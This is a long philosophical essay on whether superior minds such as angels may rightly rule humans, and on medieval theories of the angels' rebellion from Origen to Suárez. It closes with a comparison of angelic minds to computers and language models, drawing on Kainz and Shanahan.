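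Augustine is writing here about humans who rule other humans, and he believed that God governs through angels, so a reader has to extend his argument to superior minds. Genesis gives humans rule over animals but not over other humans, and Augustine's explanation is that humans are rational. If reason protects a woman from being another human's property, it should also protect her from being an angel's, since the angel's greater reason doesn't make her any less rational.

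Augustine compares humans and angels in book XI, chapter 16 of *The City of God*. By nature, he says, living things rank above lifeless ones, those with senses above those without, intelligent ones above unintelligent ones, and immortal angels above mortal humans. People often value things by their usefulness instead. Everyone would rather have bread in the house than mice, though mice are alive, and buyers may pay more for a horse than for a slave. Augustine adds that will and love count for so much in rational creatures that good humans rank above bad angels by the standard of justice.

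For Augustine, a decent shepherd is worth more than the devil, who is still an angel with an angel's intellect. This breaks the link between intelligence and worth that Abdiel's "worthiest" might suggest. But Augustine is comparing value here and doesn't mention authority. He also still ranks good angels above humans by nature and no lower in justice.

His comparison helps only someone who can tell good angels from bad ones, which Augustine thought very difficult. In book XIX he counts the ability of demons to pass for good angels among the miseries of human life, and he says people need God's mercy to avoid befriending them by mistake. A person who handed over her judgement to a wiser mind would lose her main way of noticing that it was wicked.

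### Ruling the free and owning slaves

Aquinas begins *Whether in the state of innocence man would have been master*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, with Augustine's statement that rational creatures should rule only irrational ones. He answers by distinguishing two kinds of master. One kind uses a slave for his own benefit. Unlike a free person, who is in charge of himself, a slave exists for someone else. Aquinas thinks this must cause pain, because everyone wants his own good and hates giving it up to another, so such mastery would not have existed in Eden. The other kind directs free people towards their own good or the common good, and Aquinas thinks this would have existed even if nobody had sinned.

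He gives two reasons. The first is that people live together and want many different things, so someone has to attend to what they need in common. This would be true even of people who never did wrong, since they could not each choose the date of the harvest. But this reason shows only that a group needs someone to decide, and a competent person whom the others accepted might do that as well as the wisest.

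His second reason is closer to the argument from superior intellect. If one person had surpassed another in knowledge and virtue, it would have been unfitting not to use those gifts to benefit others. He cites 1 Peter 4:10, which tells people to use their gifts to serve one another, and Augustine's remark that the just command out of a duty to counsel and not from a love of power. This reason gives the wiser person a duty to others but not necessarily a right to rule them, just as a surgeon may have a duty to offer her skill even though her patients may refuse the operation.

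Aquinas also points out that nobody in Eden was better off than the angels, and that some angels rule others, since one order is called the Dominations. If being ruled does not degrade an angel, it need not degrade a human. This answers the objection that all subjection is shameful, but it does not show that every superior is entitled to subjects.

Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas denies that just anyone's reason is competent to make law. Making law belongs to the whole people or to whoever has care of them. A private person can give advice but cannot compel anyone to follow it. A law also has to be made known to the people it binds. So an angel's advice, however wise the angel is, becomes law only if someone has put the angel in charge of a community and the community can learn what it has ordered. Together with the distinction between free subjects and slaves, this gives a more careful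 position than the chapter on wise men and fools. A ruler needs both an office and a concern for the good of the ruled, and wisdom alone does not provide either.

Later Catholics used Aquinas's distinction to explain what Augustine meant. Robert Bellarmine (1542–1621), a Jesuit cardinal, argues in *De Laicis* that Augustine was speaking of slavery in the strict sense. Political rule existed earlier, he says, because Adam's sons and grandsons were subject to Adam before anyone had built a city. This reading fits most of Augustine's chapter, which is about slaves and their masters, but it fits less well with his remark about kings, whose subjects need not be slaves.

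### Locke's condition

John Locke gave the most famous defence of natural equality in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), but he applied it only to creatures "of the same species and rank". He writes that nothing is more evident than that such creatures, with the same advantages and faculties, should be equal, with none subject to another. He allows one exception, when God clearly declares that one of them is set above the rest.

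Locke's natural equality holds among creatures of the same species and rank, so it does not protect humans from angels. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he thought there were probably more kinds of creature above us than below us. In chapter 4 of the *Second Treatise*, he defines natural liberty as freedom from any superior power "on earth", a definition that does not cover powers in heaven.

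Another passage in Locke looks worse for humans. He says people may not destroy each other as if they existed for one another's use, as "the inferior ranks of creatures" exist for human use. A higher creature could reply that humans are one of the inferior ranks and exist for its use.

But Locke has a second reason, which doesn't depend on equality. He holds that God made humans, so they are his property, sent into the world on his business and meant to last as long as he pleases. An angel that used or killed a human for its own ends would be damaging something that belongs to God. God also made animals, but in the *First Treatise* Locke argues that humans may use them because God gave permission in Genesis. An angel would need similar permission to use humans, and Genesis doesn't give it.

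Locke also answers the claim that ordinary adults are like children beside an angel. In chapter 6 he says that parents may govern children only until the children have enough reason to understand the law they live under. After that a son is as free as his father, even if his father is still wiser. Talent and merit can earn someone respect or precedence, but not jurisdiction over other people. The age of freedom depends on what the law requires a person to understand, so the existence of a more intelligent being doesn't raise it. A defender of angelic rule could reply that humans do not really understand the law of nature, but would then have to explain how God can justly hold them to it.

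### The pope, the king and the physician

People have also used arguments about higher minds to claim power over other humans. On 18 November 1302, during a bitter dispute with Philip IV of France, Pope Boniface VIII issued the bull *Unam Sanctam*. He describes two swords, a spiritual one that priests use and a material one that kings and soldiers use with the priests' permission. Paul had told the Romans that the powers that exist are "ordained" by God. Boniface takes this to mean that God has put them in order, so one sword must be under the other. He supports this with a law he attributes to Dionysius, that the lowest things reach the highest through intermediaries. He concludes that kings come under the pope, and ends by declaring that every human being must be subject to the pope to be saved.

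According to Catholic Answers' *Unam Sanctam* (2019), the text appears to owe something to Giles of Rome, the archbishop of Bourges, who had come to Boniface's council in defiance of the king. Catholic Planet's *Unam Sanctam*, a translation with a commentary, traces the law to Dionysius's *Ecclesiastical Hierarchy*, where the first members of the hierarchy lead the second to God's splendour. Dionysius is describing how members of the church pass on light from God, but Boniface turns this into a right to judge kings. He also says that a higher power judges a lower one that goes wrong, but that only God can judge the highest. Under that rule, people subject to the highest power on earth could do nothing about its mistakes.

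John of Paris, a Dominican like Aquinas, answered this kind of argument in a treatise on royal and papal power at about the same time. Historians disagree over whether he had read the bull. He accepted that priests have a higher dignity than kings because they lead people to a higher end, but he denied that a higher dignity gives authority over everything beneath it. He compared them to a teacher and a physician in a large household. The teacher leads the family to knowledge of the truth, which is nobler than bodily health, yet nobody thinks the physician must take the teacher's orders when he mixes medicines, because the head of the household appointed both and did not put the physician under the teacher in that work.

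Aquinas had pointed out that a navigator directs a shipbuilder because the navigator knows what the ship is for. That example works because a ship exists to sail. A teacher has no similar claim to direct a physician, because patients do not want health only so that they can study. John's reply also applies to angels. Even if an angel understands everything better than any king or carpenter does, God, as the head of the household, still decides whether the carpenter works for the angel or for God directly.

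People still use the older argument. Mirus (2025), in *St. Thomas on why hierarchy is good for everyone*, writes that Satan's greatest modern victory has been to convince people that hierarchy is oppressive. He draws on Aquinas's argument that a world with many degrees of goodness is better than a world with only one. Even if that is true, it supports only the existence of higher creatures, not a right to rule. In the same way, a parish may benefit from having a great violinist without having to let her chair the council.

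### When all rule ends

Medieval students read Paul's letters with short explanatory notes called glosses. The gloss on 1 Corinthians 15:24, where Christ does away with every rule and authority, says that angels preside over angels, demons over demons, and humans over humans for as long as this world lasts. All such rule will stop once God has gathered everyone in. Augustine had alluded to the same verse at the end of his chapter on slavery, and in the next chapter he says that nobody in heaven will have the duty of ruling others, because nobody there will need to be ruled.

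This counts against the view that a superior mind has a right to rule simply because it is superior. Angels will not become less intelligent at the end of the world, so if their intelligence gave them authority, they should keep it forever.

In question 108 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that the orders of angels will remain, because their nature and grace will still differ, but that they will no longer lead others to God. He compares them to soldiers of different ranks, who have different duties in battle and in the victory parade. On this view, a higher mind has a reason to govern only while someone below it still needs help reaching her goal. This is a sensible account of a guide, whose job ends when the traveler arrives. It makes authority depend on the weaker party's needs, which the stronger party's abilities do not create.

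### A woman and a boat

One case shows how these accounts differ in practice. A healthy, sane woman plans to cross a strait alone in a small boat. A being that understands wind and water far better than she does foresees that the boat will sink. It could tell her so, or try to persuade her to stay home. It could also order her to stay, or make a hole in the boat the night before.

The argument from superior intellect alone would allow all four, and would also allow them for her marriage, her diet and her choice of books, since the being always knows more than she does. Its right to rule her would have no natural limit, which is a good reason to reject the second premise even if the being would never make a mistake.

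Aquinas would certainly let an angel warn and persuade her, because that is much of what guardians do. An order would bind her if God had sent the angel to give it and she could recognise it as an order. Damaging the boat is less of a problem for him than one might expect. In book III, chapter 88 of the *Contra Gentiles*, he says that only God can directly cause acts of the will, but a hole in the boat would stop her getting what she wants without acting on her will.

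In the Bible, angels sometimes override human choices. In Genesis 19 the angels at Sodom warn Lot to leave, and when he lingers, they take him, his wife and his daughters by the hand and lead them out of the city. They tell the family not to look back, but Lot's wife does, and no angel stops her. In Numbers 22 an angel with a drawn sword blocks the prophet Balaam's road three times, and Balaam beats his donkey, which can see the angel when he can't. God had sent the angels in both stories, so neither shows what an angel may do just because it knows better.

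Augustine's answer depends on whether the being has charge of her. He thinks everyone should do a neighbour good where possible, which would include warning her. The head of a household may go further and correct its members with words or even blows, because sparing someone can leave her to do worse. A stranger without that office could only talk to her. But the office can be broad. Years before he wrote book XIX, Augustine had defended the use of Roman law to force the Donatists, members of a rival church in North Africa, into the Catholic one for their own good. He believed God did not create people to be masters of one another, but he also thought sinners might need coercion.

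Milton's Paradise Lost comes close to this case. Before the fall, God sends Raphael to warn Adam of his enemy and remind him that he is free, partly so that humans will have no excuse if they disobey. When angels find Satan whispering in Eve's ear, they drive him out of the garden but do not restrain her. When Satan returns, Eve wants to work alone. Adam, whom Milton treats as the wiser of the two, warns her of the danger, argues with her, and then lets her go. After they have both eaten the fruit, she asks why he did not forbid her to go. He answers that he had warned her, and that anything more would have been force, and "force upon free Will hath here no place". In Book X, Milton adds that God did not hinder Satan's attempt either, because Adam and Eve were strong enough to resist.

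Eve's complaint deserves more sympathy than Adam gives it. Her mistake ruined a great many other people, and someone who can foresee that much harm has more reason to intervene than the being on the shore has to stop a sailor who risks only herself. Milton answers that forced obedience would have been worthless to God. That may be true of a test of loyalty, but the sailor's decision is not such a test.

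For Locke, it matters what she is trying to do. He thinks nobody may destroy herself, because she belongs to God, so if she means to drown, she is breaking the law of nature. He also thinks anyone may enforce that law, although he mostly has in mind people who harm others. If she only wants to make a risky crossing, she may act as she thinks fit without asking permission. The being may warn her and argue with her until she casts off. To do more, it would need a clear appointment from God, which is the exception Locke allows, and she could reasonably ask for evidence of that appointment before giving up the crossing.

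## How an angel could rebel

The being that watches the woman and her boat wishes her well, and the argument about its right to rule started from that premise. Christians could not assume that every angel was well-meaning, because they believed that God made all angels good and that some of them, perhaps including the greatest, then turned against him.

Hoffmann (2021), in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, notes that the rebel angels understood the good, had no passions to disturb their judgement, and had done nothing wrong before. Their rebellion is therefore harder to explain than a human crime, which we can usually attribute to ignorance, passion, or habits the criminal picked up when he was young. Aristotle, whose account of action shaped the debate from the 1220s, held that people do wrong through some kind of ignorance and become wicked by doing wrong repeatedly.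 Hoffmann thinks Aristotle would have found it absurd that the angels could do wrong without such ignorance and become permanently wicked through one act.

Medieval theologians valued the case of the rebel angel because it was simple. An angel's first choice depends only on what it thinks and wills, not on hunger or tiredness, which can affect a human's choice. Hoffmann compares the case to modern philosophers' thought experiments because it isolates the question of whether a mind with nothing wrong with it could still choose badly.

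The Bible contains little about the rebellion. Most medieval students learned the story from the *Sentences*, a textbook that Peter Lombard compiled in the twelfth century. In his version, all the angels were good for at least a short time. Then Lucifer, the highest of them, wanted to equal God, and others consented to his sin. They fell together into the misty air around the earth, where they tempt humans until the last judgement.

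### Origen's equal minds

One of the earliest full theories is in Origen's *On First Principles*, written in Alexandria around 230. In the preface, he writes that the Church teaches that the devil exists but has not clearly explained what the devil is. Most people thought he was an angel who rebelled and persuaded as many other angels as he could to join him. Origen found support for this in Isaiah 14, a poem mocking a king of Babylon as the fallen morning star, "Lucifer" in Latin, who planned to climb above the clouds and be like the Most High.

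In Origen's theory, God created all rational minds equal, because nothing in God gave him a reason to favour one over another. Nearly all of them grew tired of attending to him. Those that drifted a little became angels, those that drifted further became humans, and those that drifted furthest became demons. Origen compares them to a man who has learned geometry or medicine, stops practising, and gradually forgets everything he learned.

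A fall through neglect is easier to imagine, since neglect needs no dramatic motive. But it is still hard to see why a mind enjoying the best thing there is would get tired of it. Origen adopted the theory mainly to defend God's justice. Critics asked why God makes one creature an archangel and another a child born into misery, and Origen answered that each has the place it earned. Angels would then rank above us because they have behaved better. The devil is hard to fit into this theory, because he fell furthest, yet Christians thought him far more cunning than any human.

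Origen also held that every rational creature is capable of both good and evil. In the translation of *De Principiis* at Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, he compares this to the way any man could become a sailor, though it doesn't follow that every man will. If demons are still capable of good, they might return to their former state. *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology* (Braekman, 2023) quotes Jerome, who accused Origen of teaching that demons could become humans, suffer for a while in human bodies and climb back to the heights they fell from. Origen complained in a letter that opponents had misreported him as promising salvation to the devil.

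Augustine rejected the idea that fallen angels could return to God, because Jesus speaks in Matthew 25:41 of an eternal fire prepared for the devil and his angels. Aquinas adds an objection that does not depend on a biblical passage. He argues that if every will could always change between good and evil, the good angels could still fall, and that nobody who might lose his happiness is completely happy.

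### Augustine on looking for the cause

In book XII of *The City of God*, Augustine asks what made the bad angels bad, and answers with an example about humans. Two men, alike in body and mind, see the same beautiful body. One gives in to the temptation to enjoy it unlawfully, and the other does not. The beautiful body can't explain the difference, because both men saw it, and their temperaments can't either, because they were the same. If someone says that the man who gave in corrupted his own will, Augustine replies that the man was certainly good beforehand, and asks why he did it (translation at Bibliothek der Kirchenväter).

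Augustine thinks it is futile to look for an efficient cause of the first evil will, meaning something that brought it about. If another evil will caused it, then it was not the first, and if something good caused it, then good produces evil. He says it has only a "deficient" cause, a falling away from what is greater to what is less. He compares looking for this cause to trying to see darkness or hear silence, since we know darkness through our eyes only by failing to see anything.

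Augustine does say why such a failure is possible: natures that God made from nothing can fail, unlike God himself. This explains how an angel could fall but not why a particular angel did, because God made the good angels from nothing too. Augustine insists that the failure was voluntary, and that God was therefore just to punish it.

Augustine is afraid of giving the good angels credit that belongs to God. He says that God must have created their good will, and that if all the angels began equally good, God gave more help to those who stayed loyal. This preserves God's generosity but makes him seem less fair, because it doesn't explain why he gave less help to the angels who fell.

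### Anselm's angel with two wills

Anselm asked what an angel would need to be capable of sin. In chapters 12 to 14 of *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue between a teacher and a student, the teacher asks the student to imagine God making an angel one part at a time.

At first the angel is able to will but has not yet willed anything. It can't start by itself, because to make itself will something, it would already have to will to do so. God must therefore give it its first will.

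Suppose that God gives an angel only a will for its own advantage. It can then want nothing but happiness. The more happiness it understands to be possible, the more it wants, so it will want to be like God if it sees that nothing could be happier. If it can't have the best things, it will settle for the pleasures of animals. None of this is wicked, because the angel has no alternative. Now suppose that God gives it only a will for justice, which for Anselm means willing what is right because it is right. This angel would never do wrong, but it would deserve no praise, because it has no alternative either.

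An angel that can be just therefore needs both wills. Its will for advantage draws it towards happiness, and its will for justice limits how much happiness it may want. Anselm thinks there was some further good that the angels did not yet have and that it was not yet right for them to want. He admits he doesn't know what it was. Some angels wanted it anyway. The others gave it up for the sake of justice, and God then gave it to them as a reward. The rebels lost justice but kept their will for happiness, so they still want happiness they can't have.

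Hause, reviewing *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, defends the importance of the loyal angels' sacrifice in Anselm's account, where they choose justice at the expense of advantage. Hoffmann had written that Anselm's angel cannot "bypass" its will for happiness, and Hause objects that readers may conclude that nobody can make such a choice.

In Anselm's account, the devil knew that he was doing wrong and would deserve punishment, but he did not know that God would actually punish him. If he had known, his wish to be happy would have stopped him, but avoiding sin for that reason would not have made him just.

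Near the end, the student asks why the devil abandoned justice when he could have kept it, and the teacher answers that he did so only because he willed to. The two wills explain how the devil could choose between loyalty and rebellion, but Anselm doesn't claim that they explain why he chose rebellion.

### Aquinas: wanting a good thing in the wrong way

Aquinas discusses the fall in the nine articles of the *Summa Theologiae* collected in New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*. He argues first that any creature, left to its own nature, can sin, because an act goes wrong when it departs from a standard. If an engraver's hand were the standard of good engraving, it could never engrave badly. Only God's will is its own standard. A creature's will can go wrong because it should follow God's, as a soldier's will should follow his commander's.

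Aquinas then distinguishes two ways of sinning. An adulterer chooses something bad in itself because desire or habit makes it seem good to him at the time. An angel has no passions and had formed no habits, so its first sin could not have been of this kind. But a person can also choose something good in the wrong way, for example by praying without regard for the Church's rules about the order of prayer. He need not believe anything false to do this, only fail to consider something he should. Aquinas says the angel sinned in this second way, by seeking its own good without regard for God's will.

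Aquinas thinks the devil sought happiness and wanted to resemble God by depending on nobody for it. Either the devil settled for the happiness that his own nature could reach and turned away from the greater happiness that God gives by grace, or he wanted the greater happiness but meant to get it by himself. Aquinas denies that the devil tried to become God's equal, because the devil knew that this was impossible. He also thinks that no creature wants to become another kind of thing, since a donkey that turned into a horse would no longer exist.

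Aquinas thinks the two descriptions more or less agree, but the first is better. A mind that understood its own nature perfectly would know it could not reach the greater happiness without help, so the second description has the devil wanting something impossible, which Aquinas had just ruled out.

The first sin was pride, which Aquinas defines as refusing to be subject to a superior when subjection is due. He thinks a wish to rule others came with it. What exists by itself is the cause of everything else, so a creature that wants to be the source of its own happiness will also want others to depend on it. Envy came next, because the devil wanted to be uniquely excellent and so regarded anything good in humans as a loss to himself.

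This is a believable account of how a very able creature might go wrong. A surgeon with no gaps in his medical knowledge might still refuse to let a colleague check his work, because he wants his patients to recover but also wants to be the only reason they do.

The weakest part of the account is the angel's failure to consider God's will. In another work, *On Evil*, Aquinas compares the angel to a carpenter who isn't holding his ruler. The carpenter does nothing wrong until he cuts without it. But a carpenter may be tired or in a hurry, and the angel was neither, so it is hard to see why one angel considered God's will and another did not.

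Hoffmann argues that every medieval theory eventually runs into this difficulty, and that all end up agreeing with Augustine that an evil choice has no ultimate explanation. Hause thinks this goes too far, because John of Pouilly, who taught in Paris in the early fourteenth century, traced the bad choice to negligence and seems to have believed he had explained it. Hause is probably right about what John believed, but one can still ask why the angel was negligent.

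Aquinas also thought that the devil must have been good in the first instant of his existence. If he had sinned in his very first act, the fault would have been his maker's, just as the limp of a child born with a defective leg comes from whatever caused the defect. So Aquinas held that all the angels acted well in their first act, and that some sinned in their second while the others did not.

### Scotus: knowing better and choosing worse

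Hoffmann calls Aquinas an intellectualist, someone who explains free action mainly through the intellect, and contrasts him with voluntarists, who explain it mainly through the will. Voluntarists feared that if every bad choice begins with a flaw in thinking, then sin is only a kind of mistake, and people do not usually deserve punishment for mistakes. Some intellectualist propositions were among the 219 that Bishop Tempier condemned in 1277.

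Duns Scotus, a voluntarist, recast Anselm's two wills as two inclinations of a single will. An angel seeks its own good through the inclination to advantage. The inclination to justice lets it love a thing for its own worth and keep the first inclination in check. Scotus thought that an angel with only the first inclination would want whatever its intellect presented as most to its advantage, much as a hungry dog wants meat. The second inclination makes the angel free because it lets the angel want its own happiness less strongly than it could.

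The devil's sin was a failure to use this restraint. He loved himself too much, and so he wanted happiness too much. Scotus says he could have done this by wanting happiness for his own sake and not for God's, by wanting it sooner than God intended, or by wanting it without earning it. Scotus thought that such a craving was more like lust than like pride in the strict sense, although it was not bodily.

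Unlike Aquinas, Scotus thought the devil could have wished to be God's equal while knowing he never could be. Scotus is right that people can wish for the impossible, as a father may wish he had died in place of his son. But the father can't do anything to make it happen, so a wish of this kind explains the devil's state of mind better than his rebellion.

Scotus held that the will can sin even when the intellect has made no error and overlooked nothing, according to *The Angelic Will*, a chapter of a Thomist handbook that disagrees with him. This makes the devil fully responsible, because he saw what was best and chose something else. But then nothing in his mind could explain the choice, and Hause observes that voluntarists had trouble making sense of a will that moves itself. If a loyal angel and a rebel had the same knowledge and the same two inclinations, Scotus can explain why they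 chose differently no better than Augustine could explain why his two men did.

### Why the fallen do not repent

Nearly all medieval theologians agreed that the rebel angels will never return to God, and many held that they cannot. The doctrine that an angel cannot reverse its first free choice for or against God is called fixity of will. Aquinas defends it in question 64 of the first part of the *Summa*, which is available in Latin and English at isidore.co. He quotes John of Damascus, who said that the fall is to angels what death is to humans, the point after which there is no pardon.

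Aquinas explains the permanence of an angel's choice by how angels think. The will follows the intellect, and because humans reason step by step, they can go back over a decision, consider the other side and change their minds. An angel grasps things at once and without wavering, as we see that a whole is greater than its part. Its will is free until it chooses, and then it keeps to that choice forever. This is also why the good angels can never fall.

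Aquinas considers five objections. One is that God's mercy is infinite and ought to be able to reach a demon. He replies that mercy frees those who repent, and demons cannot repent. Another is that humans get a second chance because someone else led them into sin, and the lower demons could say the same. Aquinas answers only that this is not the whole reason humans can be forgiven. That may be true, but he doesn't explain why being led into sin should count for nothing in the demons' case.

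A third objection is that the devil can no longer be proud, since he has lost the excellence he was proud of. Aquinas replies that the devil still wants what he wanted, although he no longer believes he can get it. He is like a man who set out to commit murder and has lost the power to do it, but would still kill if he could.

This reply concedes a good deal, because if the devil has stopped believing that he can get what he wanted, he has learned something relevant to his choice since he made it. A worse problem is that the loyal angels and the rebels had the same kind of unwavering intellect before they chose, and it did not determine what they chose, so it is not obvious why it should keep them from changing their minds afterwards. A defender of Aquinas can answer that the choice gave each angel an ultimate goal, by which it now judges everything else it learns. *Aquinas on the Fixity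 of the Will After Death* (Feser 2024) defends Aquinas's position and his claim that a human soul becomes fixed in a similar way once it leaves the body.

Scotus rejected the argument that demons cannot repent because of how angels think. *The Angelic Will* says he held that the demons committed many mortal sins and could have repented after each one, until God decreed that they could not. This view makes it easier to recognise the demons as free agents but harder to defend God, who stops helping creatures who could still have used the help. Aquinas himself later stopped relying on angelic psychology alone. Braekman, following Hoffmann, notes that in *On Evil*, his last treatment of the subject, Aquinas also says that God does not give the demons the grace to turn back.

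Braekman explains how the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) continued the dispute. As Suárez read him, Scotus believed that the demons' wills are still intact, so they keep the power to choose good but their malice prevents them from using it. Suárez thought this was contradictory and argued that demons can choose only between evils. A demon may do something outwardly good, such as telling the truth, but Suárez says an act is morally good only if someone does it because it is right, and demons always have another motive.

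Scotus's view is not contradictory, however, since a miser may be able to give money away yet never do it. Suárez also calls the demons' inability a "moral impossibility", and explains that the damned never act well, not even rarely. This is close to the view he had criticised in Scotus.

### Refusing to honour Adam

In the theologians' accounts, the angels rebel before much has happened to them. An older story, in chapters 12 to 16 of the Latin *Life of Adam and Eve*, gives Satan a specific grievance. Scholars have dated this Jewish or Christian work anywhere from the first century to the fourth or later. After Adam and Eve have left paradise, Adam asks the devil why he hates them, and the devil blames Adam for the loss of his place in heaven.

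In the Life of Adam and Eve, Satan says that when God made Adam in his image, the archangel Michael called all the angels to worship the image of God. Satan refused, telling Michael that Adam was younger than he was and inferior to him, and ought to worship him instead. The angels under Satan also refused. When Michael warned him that God would be angry, Satan answered with the boast from Isaiah about setting his throne above the stars. God threw Satan and his angels out of heaven, and Satan deceived Eve because he could not bear to see Adam happy. In the Qur'an, Iblis likewise refuses to bow to Adam, saying that God made him from fire and Adam from clay.

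Nobody in the Latin story denies that Satan was created before Adam or that he has the higher nature. He wrongly concludes that a higher creature can never owe honour to a lower one, even when God commands it. The command to worship Adam is surprising, since angels in Revelation refuse worship from humans, but Michael presents it as worship of God's image and not of Adam for his own sake.

Augustine and Aquinas both thought that envy could not have been the first sin, because a creature resents another's good fortune only if it already wants to rank higher. They are right that pride must come first, but the story is compatible with that. Satan could have been proud before he met Adam, and the command could have brought his pride out, just as many people do not discover how much they mind being second until someone else is promoted.

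### Suárez and the announcement of the incarnation

Suárez also traced the rebellion to a refusal, but with Christ in Adam's place. In his treatise on the angels, he proposed that God told them, while they were still free to choose, that his Son would become human and that they would have to adore him. Hebrews 1:6, where God orders the angels to worship the Son, seemed to support this. On Suárez's account, Lucifer was the finest of all creatures and thought that if God was going to unite himself with any created nature, it should be his own. He would not accept a human as his head. Milton's Satan rebels on a similar occasion, when God proclaims his Son king.

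This theory has an advantage over Aquinas's. Aquinas said that no creature wants to become another kind of thing, because the creature would then cease to exist. But Christians believe that Christ's human nature remained human when God took it on, so an angel united to God in the same way would have remained an angel. Lucifer could therefore have wanted to be called God without wanting to stop being himself.

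The theory also requires God to have planned the incarnation before anyone had sinned. Scotus had taught something like this, but Aquinas thought it more likely that God became human only because humans fell. Another difficulty is 1 Corinthians 2:8, where Paul says that the rulers of this age would not have crucified Jesus if they had known who he was. Aquinas took these rulers to include the demons and concluded that the demons understood the incarnation only imperfectly. If Lucifer had rebelled over the incarnation, he ought to have recognised it when it happened. Suárez could reply that Lucifer knew it would happen but not when or in whom. The most serious problem is that no biblical writer describes the announcement, and Hebrews does not mention any angel who refused.

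### How one revolt became many

In Revelation 12:4 a dragon sweeps a third of the stars out of heaven with its tail, and Christians took the stars to be angels who followed the devil. Aquinas says in question 63 that the devil caused their sin by a kind of exhortation, not by force. He thinks they all sinned in the same instant, because angels need no time to speak or deliberate. One could propose rebellion and the others agree at once, as a listener accepts an obvious truth on hearing it, so none of them could wait to see what happened to the first rebel.

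Aquinas explains why even proud creatures would accept a leader. He says a proud person would normally prefer to serve a greater master but will choose a lesser one if he gains something by it. The followers wanted to reach happiness by their own powers, and this leader offered them that. They were also already below him by nature.

Some of the angels who stayed loyal had also been subordinate to the chief rebel. In *Of God and His Creatures*, Aquinas says that they were right to withdraw from that subordination, although the rebel was higher than they were. They were like junior officers whose colonel orders them to join a mutiny. They could keep faith with God only by disobeying their natural superior, and Aquinas doesn't suggest that they needed to understand more than he did to be right. Aquinas thinks that most angels stayed loyal.

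Aquinas says in question 64 that the rebels kept their intellects, because an angel is too simple for God to punish it by taking away part of its nature, as a man might be punished by losing a hand. The demons therefore know as much about the natural world as they ever did. They also keep some natural knowledge of God, though it does not make them better. They learn fewer of God's secrets than the good angels do, and they have entirely lost the knowledge that leads to loving him.

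The fallen angels also kept their ranks. In question 109, Aquinas argues that lower demons still obey higher ones because they share a hatred of humans and God's justice, not because they are friends. He adds that wicked people commonly submit to someone stronger who can help them get what they want. Leading doesn't benefit the higher demons, since those who are first in doing evil are the most miserable. *On the Wickedness of Demons*, a selection from the same part of the *Summa*, describes demons assigning some of their number to attack humans, in imitation of the way God sends angels to help humans. Demons can talk to one another, but Aquinas denies that they illuminate one another, because illumination leads the hearer towards God, so their ranks no longer serve that purpose.

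Aquinas adds that even a low-ranking good angel has authority over demons who are naturally above it, because God's justice is stronger than any angel's natural power. This is one of his clearest statements that a creature's natural rank does not determine whom it may command.

### Does a greater mind fall more easily?

Christians disagreed about the chief rebel's original rank. John of Damascus placed him among the lower angels, as head of those in charge of the earth, while Gregory the Great thought he had been the greatest angel of all. Aquinas sees a case for each view. A higher angel has a stronger natural inclination towards God, which makes it less likely to sin, but it also has more excellence to be proud of, which gives it a stronger motive to sin. Aquinas thinks the motive matters more, because no angel had any weakness that could have pulled it into sin, and he cautiously sides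 with Gregory.

For Aquinas, then, intelligence protected the angels from every sin that comes from confusion or appetite, which includes most human wrongdoing. But it also gave them more to be proud of and made their one bad choice permanent.

Anselm, Scotus and Augustine doubted that a better intellect would keep an angel from rebelling. In Anselm's account, an angel that wills only its own advantage becomes greedier as it understands more, because it learns how much more there is to have. Scotus's devil already saw what was best, so a better intellect would not have saved him. Augustine described two men with equally good minds who still chose differently. Only Origen closely connected a mind's rank with its goodness, and he thought rank depended on goodness, since minds sank when they stopped attending to God.

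Ezekiel 28 describes a fallen cherub, and Christians applied the passage to the devil. Aquinas explains that "cherub" means fullness of knowledge, which is compatible with mortal sin, whereas "seraph" refers to the heat of love for God, which is not. That is why, he says, the Bible gives demons the names Cherubim and Powers but never calls any of them Seraphim.

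## Are artificial minds like angelic minds?

A cherub could sin despite its great knowledge, but nobody in that dispute doubted that it knew things. Writers who compare angels with artificial intelligence (AI) often doubt that machines know things. They mostly mean large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train such a model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, and it then answers questions by producing one word at a time. The question of whether such a system is a mind comes before the question of whether anyone should obey it, because a doctrine about created minds may not apply otherwise.

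### A computer with the parts of an angel

Howard Kainz, a philosopher at Marquette University, wrote a master's thesis on Aquinas's angels in the 1960s and later grew fond of computers. In *Certain Angelic Characteristics of Computers* (1993), he suggested, half in jest, that people become addicted to computers because of the same qualities that fascinated medieval theologians in angels, such as speed and vast memory. He gave a more serious version at a philosophy congress in 1998 and updated it in *How Is an Angel Like a Computer?* (Catholic Exchange, 2011). The table gives his main comparisons.

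| Computer | Angel, according to Aquinas |
|---|---|
| Processor chip with no moving parts | A form without matter, which knows itself completely |
| Read-only memory, fixed at the factory | Knowledge the angel has through its own nature |
| Working memory (RAM) | Capacity to receive more, which is greater in lower angels |
| Hard drive | Memory in the intellect, with no memory of sensations |
| Operating system installed before sale | Ideas that God gives the angel at its creation |
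| New software that can do whatever the old could | Higher angels' ideas, which contain those of lower angels |
| Network of servers | Higher angels who illuminate lower ones |

Several of these comparisons fail. A chip has no moving parts, but it still has billions of transistors, whereas Aquinas's angel has no parts. More working memory makes a computer better, but a greater capacity to receive marks an angel as lower, because it has more to gain. A higher angel needs fewer ideas, while new software usually does more by adding code. Kainz himself points out that a higher angel gives a lower one no new ideas and only helps it see more in those it has, which is unlike sending someone a file.

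The comparison with angels, who receive their ideas at creation, suits a language model better than it suited the computers of 2011. The model has most of its knowledge before anyone uses it, and it did not get that knowledge by looking at trees or horses. But a company can run thousands of copies of one model that differ only in the machines they run on. Aquinas thought that two dogs differ in much this way, because they are made of different matter, but that angels cannot because they have no matter.

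In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites Aquinas's study of angels as an early philosophical treatment of minds without bodies. He explains that language models are disembodied, because they have no body through which to perceive the world and act in it, but not immaterial, since they run on physical computers. Aquinas derives most of what is special about angels from their having no matter, so lacking a body does not make a machine much like an angel.

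### Faster, but still in steps

Kainz finally conceded that computers perform operations in sequence, whereas an angel understands at once. He thought the difference would be smaller if angels had some incorporeal kind of matter, as he believed Scotus had taught, because they might then reason in steps too.

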